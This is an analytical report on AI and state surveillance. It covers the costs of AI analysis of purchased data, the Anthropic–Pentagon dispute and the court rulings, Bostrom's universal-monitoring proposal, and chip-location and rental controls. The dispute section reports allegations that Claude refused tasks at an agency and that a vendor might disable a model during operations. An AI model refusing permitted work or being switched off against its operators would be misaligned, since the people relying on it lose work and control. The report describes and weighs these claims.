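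A private search can also count as a government search if officials are involved enough. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests by private railways, including some that federal rules allowed but did not require. The government had encouraged the tests and wanted access to the results. Lower courts often ask whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the private party was mainly trying to help them.

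Under these tests, Anthropic's nuclear classifier is probably a private search. The NNSA supplied expertise, but the company chose to build the system, has its own reasons to keep weapon-makers off its service, and did not give the agency real chats. The answer would be less clear if the government required AI companies to scan every conversation and report what they found. A defendant could then argue that the scan was an unlawful search and ask the judge to exclude the evidence, so a duty to screen might uncover more suspects but make some of them harder to convict.

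### Purchased data and cheap analysis

The Stored Communications Act stops a company from freely giving its customer records to the government, but lets it sell them to private buyers, except for the contents of messages. Data brokers collect these records, along with location data from phone apps, and government agencies can buy both. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to get a suspect's phone location history from the phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy.

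Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report released in 2023 that commercial data covered nearly everyone and could reveal details that agencies could once learn only by targeting a person. In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published letters in which the NSA confirmed buying records of Americans' internet connections, though not the contents. That April, the House voted 219 to 199 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the bill did not become law.

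Until recently, an agency with this much data needed people to read it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case on police tracking that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one suspect around the clock took a team of officers, so police did it only for serious crimes.

AI could greatly reduce the labor needed to read surveillance records. As a rough calculation, suppose an agency holds 20,000 words of purchased records and messages on each of a million people. If an analyst needs an hour and a half to read one file, reading them all would take 750 analysts a full year. A language model processes text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of a word. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, it could process one file for about 8 cents and all of them for $80,000. For 300 million people, using the model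 would cost $24 million, while reading the files by hand would take 225,000 analysts a year.

The model would make mistakes, and the agency would still need staff to follow up its results. But the agency would no longer need a reason to choose whose file to read first. It could search every file for people who attended a protest or met a particular journalist, even though each record alone might reveal very little.

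AI could also weaken rules that depend on what an analyst types. Instead of running a US-person query under Section 702, an analyst might ask a model to summarise every suspicious valve order in the database. The summary could name Anna, the sales manager in the earlier example, even though the analyst never searched for her, and rules written for search terms do not clearly cover that.

The same methods could help find weapons. British analysts took years to see the pattern in Khan's purchases, and a model might have connected the orders sooner. A model could also protect innocent people's privacy by discarding personal messages before anyone reads them. These benefits are largest where an agency already has a list of suspects or companies, so it does not need files on the whole population.

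### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

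Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits. It could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, the version for national security users, or change the model after delivery. It could therefore monitor its ordinary customers far more closely than it could monitor the agencies.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which the government can use to compel a company to supply something essential to national security.

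The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said the company's leaders had told him the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, the objection is strong, because a commander can't wait for a company's approval. The Pentagon also pointed to the refusals at the CDC and to an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

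Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The company said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) sought permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic, on how much data the government collects and what AI adds.

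The two sides disagreed more about legal surveillance than about illegal surveillance. An agency that promised to obey the law could still buy location data on millions of Americans and have a model analyse it.

### The designation and the courts

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

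Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the one before it. The judges thought that the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings went in opposite directions:

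| | Judge Rita Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law at issue | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must intend harm | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | The cause was the failed negotiation, not Anthropic's speech |
| No proper hearing beforehand | A violation of due process | Excusable, given the urgency |
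| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains much of the conflict. But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found the claim of sabotage implausible because the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic and was discussing work with it on its Mythos model. By then the Pentagon had dropped its claim that the company could secretly access a deployed model.

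The D.C. Circuit required only that Hegseth's concern be reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on Claude's refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. A model that refuses an order in combat could get people killed. But that agency, the CDC, had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had confirmed it did not object to the operation its executive had questioned.

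Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now also be a supply chain risk. Lin and the government agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The designation goes further by keeping Anthropic's products out of other companies' military contracts.

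On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Neither court had to decide whether using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would be legal.

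### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. It agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred the military from using the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud service and keep its own safeguards.

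Critics said these promises mostly restated existing law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo that later leaked, though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work. In early March, after the memo was written, OpenAI announced stronger wording that banned the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

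The ban on using purchased data is a real concession, because current law generally allows such use. If OpenAI can see how the military uses its models, it may also be better placed to notice a breach than Anthropic was. The word "intentional" is a weakness, since an agency could say it was studying foreigners and that the Americans in the results were incidental.

A limit in one company's contract also does little to restrict the Pentagon if it can buy a similar model elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. A law against the same uses would apply whichever model the Pentagon bought, and would not depend on a company's willingness to lose the contract.

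## Proposals to monitor everyone, and narrower alternatives

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out partly over the mass surveillance of Americans. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered continuously monitoring everyone on Earth, a far more thorough form of surveillance. He argued that some discoveries could leave governments with no other way to prevent a catastrophe.

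### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need materials that are very hard to make, but physicists learned this only by doing the research.

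His argument has four steps:

1. If technology keeps developing, some discovery may let one person or a small group cause enormous destruction with materials that are easy to get. Bostrom sets the bar at killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.
2. A few people would use it, whether for ideology, revenge, extortion or curiosity, and the threat of punishment would not stop them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.
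3. Milder remedies would fail. Secrets leak, or other scientists rediscover them. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Changing the minds of most would-be attackers would still leave some.
4. States would therefore have to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. An attacker could use any country that refused, so all of them would have to take part.

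The conclusion applies mainly to threats from individuals and small groups. Watching citizens would not stop governments from starting a nuclear war, and Bostrom thinks it could make such wars more likely.

### The "freedom tag"

Bostrom illustrates what full monitoring might look like with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the name because it sounds Orwellian. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the video and can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and software monitor the officers.

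He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, or $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He does not estimate what it would cost today.

Bostrom does not recommend building the system now. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't, and he does not judge whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its harms. But he does say that the possibility of a black ball is a real reason to strengthen surveillance. He also considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because the warning before an attack might be only hours or days. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and says the risk might be worth accepting.

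### Posner's balance

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had made a related case in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes the book as a study of four risks that could end advanced civilisation. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists them as asteroid strikes, runaway physics reactions, abrupt climate change and pandemics started by terrorists.

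Posner wanted governments to weigh liberty against safety as they weigh other harms and benefits. A hostile review in Mises Daily quotes his definition of civil liberties as "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority". On this view, people should have less liberty when the danger grows. The review adds that he thought people might have to accept comprehensive surveillance. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he was also open to restricting what foreign students may study, and even to the use of torture.

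Posner admitted that nobody knows how likely a catastrophic terrorist attack is, which makes the balance hard to find. One of his suggestions was to divide the cost of prevention by the loss from the disaster to see what probability would justify the spending. If the tags would prevent 1.2 billion deaths (15% of 8 billion) and a government values each life at $1 million, the loss would be $1,200 trillion. Spending $1.1 trillion a year would then make sense if it averted a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,100. That risk is fairly low, but the calculation leaves out the loss of liberty, which is the main harm.

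In a review of a later book by Posner, the privacy blog TeachPrivacy replies that most civil libertarians also weigh harms against benefits, and often conclude that a particular programme does too little against terrorism to justify the harm. The bulk collection of American phone records supports their view, because it achieved so little that Posner's own method would probably have rejected it.

### Testing the premises

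Bostrom gives no probability that a black ball exists. Nothing invented so far has let an individual devastate civilisation, and even Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy group, failed with biological weapons. But attacks are rare partly because they are hard, so their rarity is weak evidence of what would happen if one became easy. Advances in biology and AI may also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to comparing invention to drawing from an urn. New technologies build on older ones, so he thinks experts could map them in advance, identify the dangerous paths and steer research away from them. This would be far less intrusive than watching everyone. But a detailed map would also help attackers, and experts make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had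 misjudged one ingredient.

Cameras would catch some attackers. Someone wiring up glass and metal in a kitchen might look odd, but someone growing a pathogen in a laboratory might look like any other biologist. The software analysing the footage would also have to recognise a method of attack that nobody had used before. Even a good warning is useless if officials do not act on it, as when the Japanese police did nothing about the complaints about Aum.

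If the software wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once a month and an officer spent ten minutes reviewing each alarm, the system would need about 9 million full-time officers. At one false alarm per person every ten years, 75,000 would be enough, but they would still regularly be looking into innocent people's homes.

The system could also cause a catastrophe. Past dictators had to worry about plots they could not see, but a government with universal monitoring could stop opponents from ever organising. Bostrom accepts this danger and says that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule can produce people who want to destroy civilisation. His main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist whose persecution during China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite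 an alien invasion. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and such people can also emerge without totalitarian rule, since Aum's leaders lived in a democracy.

Bostrom replies that a system could require several independent bodies to agree before it operates. This depends on the bodies staying independent, and PCLOB lost its quorum when a president removed members. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. Stellar Wind, which the president ordered within weeks of the 2001 attacks, gives that argument some support.

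### Comparing the two risks

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let

- a be the yearly chance of a devastating attack without universal monitoring
- e be the share of such attacks that monitoring would stop
- t be the extra yearly chance of a lasting tyranny because the system exists
- h be how bad that tyranny would be compared with the attack, where 1 means equally bad.

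If we ignore money and everyday privacy, monitoring reduces total danger when a × e is greater than t × h. The numbers below are invented, and each later row changes one assumption from the first row.

| Assumptions | Attack risk averted per year (a × e) | Tyranny risk added per year (t × h) | Monitoring reduces the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1%, e = 50%, t = 0.02%, h = 1 | 0.05% | 0.02% | Yes |
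| Monitoring stops every attack | 0.1% | 0.02% | Yes |
| Attack is ten times less likely | 0.005% | 0.02% | No |
| Tyranny is ten times more likely | 0.05% | 0.2% | No |
| Tyranny is five times as bad | 0.05% | 0.1% | No |
| An easy method of attack exists, so a = 20% | 10% | 0.02% | Yes, by a wide margin |

Whether a surveillance system is worth its risks depends most on the chance of an attack, because that chance could be almost zero or very high. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people could make a weapon that kills billions, somebody would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. This is consistent with a 20% chance of an attack each year, which adds up to a 67% chance within five years. Even a fairly dangerous surveillance system could be worth having in those circumstances, but it would only add risk if no such weapon is possible.

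This makes the timing difficult. A government that waited for proof of the danger might build the system too late. Building it 50 years too early would add about a 1% chance of tyranny at the rate in the first row, or nearly 10% if tyranny were ten times more likely, and the weapon it was meant to guard against might never exist.

The table also compares monitoring everyone with doing nothing, which overstates the benefit of monitoring. If narrower measures could stop 40% of attacks with almost no risk of tyranny, then on the first row's assumptions, universal monitoring would lower the annual risk of an attack by only another 0.01 percentage points while raising the annual risk of tyranny by 0.02.

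### Watching inputs and limiting answers

Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These work when an attacker needs something scarce, because officials can watch only the few people who sell or handle it.

Agencies can also limit what they learn from the people they do watch. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives tells its handler whether a bag needs opening, but nothing about the clothes or letters inside. Bostrom uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that give each decision-maker only the information they legitimately need. Andrew Trask and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which separates it into five requirements. Suppose a regulator wants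 to know whether a data centre is renting too much computing power to companies from a banned country:

- **Input privacy.** The regulator's software checks the customer list without showing it to the regulator.
- **Output privacy.** The answer, a yes or a no, doesn't let anyone work out who the other customers are.
- **Input verification.** The regulator can confirm that the list is genuine and complete.
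- **Output verification.** Both sides can confirm that the software did the check correctly.
- **Flow governance.** Neither side can change the question without the other's agreement.

Cryptography can help with most of these, as it does in DNA screening. Input verification is the hardest, because a dishonest company can leave a customer off the list. Limiting what a government learns also doesn't make every search acceptable. For example, it could use the same methods to find out only whether someone had attended a protest.

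### Checking where AI chips are

Advanced AI chips are a good test of this approach. Few companies can make these chips, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers get around the rules. Senator Mike Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

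The Chip Security Act would require a way to check that exported chips have not gone to a banned country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspecting the buildings that house the chips, having companies vouch for their chips, or making the chips respond to a signal.

The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a request and the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear close unless someone copies its secret key. The same reply time to a computer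 in northern Thailand would prove little, because China is only a few hundred kilometres away. A chip that stops replying may just be broken.

The check reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what its user is computing. The industry's trade association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but has since said companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt software that can show auditors where the chips are.

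The bill may not require the signal method. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not make location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version allowed "periodic" inspections as one of several options. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but is right that a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can move the chips beforehand.

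Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Congress had not yet passed the package. A separate bill, which the Senate has passed, would give people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Rewards like these use information insiders already have, so they need no new monitoring.

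### Checking who rents them

A company can avoid a ban on buying chips by renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in south-east Asia bought restricted chips and, in some cases, sold the computing power to Chinese companies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict this. A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, or to one owned by such a company.

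The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 of these chips, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, renting 750 for a year would cost about $13 million, so students and most small companies are far below the limit.

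Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted companies. If the operator refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a banned use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until about 17 February 2027. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company might stay under it by renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, though training one model across them would be slow and difficult.

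These checks identify who owns a customer without examining what the customer types or computes, so they are much less intrusive than reading AI users' conversations, though a cautious data centre operator may collect more than the rule requires. Their legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to say that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to extend them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access might settle the question.

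In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against certain sales of advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. Chip controls mostly restrain states and large companies. They do little against the lone attackers whom Bostrom fears, since a terrorist is unlikely to train a frontier model.

### What would still take espionage

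Location and customer checks apply to chips covered by American law. Agencies cannot use them to learn about the chips China makes for itself, the abilities of its unreleased models, or its military's plans for using a model. The United States or China could also steal the other's model weights instead of training its own model. No supplier can report any of this, so the agencies would have to learn it from spies, intercepted messages and satellites.

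Satellites can help estimate the size of a project. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with a 100-megawatt power supply could run about 71,000 chips. A photograph can't show whether the chips are training a weapons model or recommending videos, and a small team with a better method might not stand out.

Accurate intelligence can make a race less dangerous. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, largely thanks to satellite photographs, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. But mistakes can increase the danger, as they did in Iraq, and an agency that wrongly reports a secret Chinese breakthrough could push American companies to cut corners on safety.

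Spying on a foreign project affects fewer people than mass surveillance, but searching for foreign spies at home also produces false positives. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding his links to China from a government agency that funded his research. They dropped the case a year later. AI companies employ many researchers born in China, and suspicion based on birthplace would harm innocent people and might drive some of them to work for a rival.

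### When inputs stop being scarce

Chip controls will become less useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model needs 20,000 chips today, and the number needed for the same abilities falls by two-thirds each year. After three years it would be about 740, just under the limit in the November rule. BIS could lower the limit, but each reduction would subject more ordinary companies and universities to the checks. The controls are even less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

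The other technologies differ in how long their inputs will stay scarce. Enriched uranium is likely to remain hard to make, although laser enrichment could make the plants smaller and easier to hide. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser enrichment. Monitoring inputs is closer to failing in biology, because machines that make DNA inside a laboratory could remove the need to order it from a supplier.

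Even then, a government could monitor only people against whom it has specific evidence. Bostrom also mentions a version of his system in which only people on a list of special concern wear the tags. Such a list would miss unknown attackers, and officials could expand it whenever they felt nervous. Defences such as outbreak monitoring and better air filters avoid both problems, because they can limit the damage from a pathogen without anyone knowing in advance who will release it.
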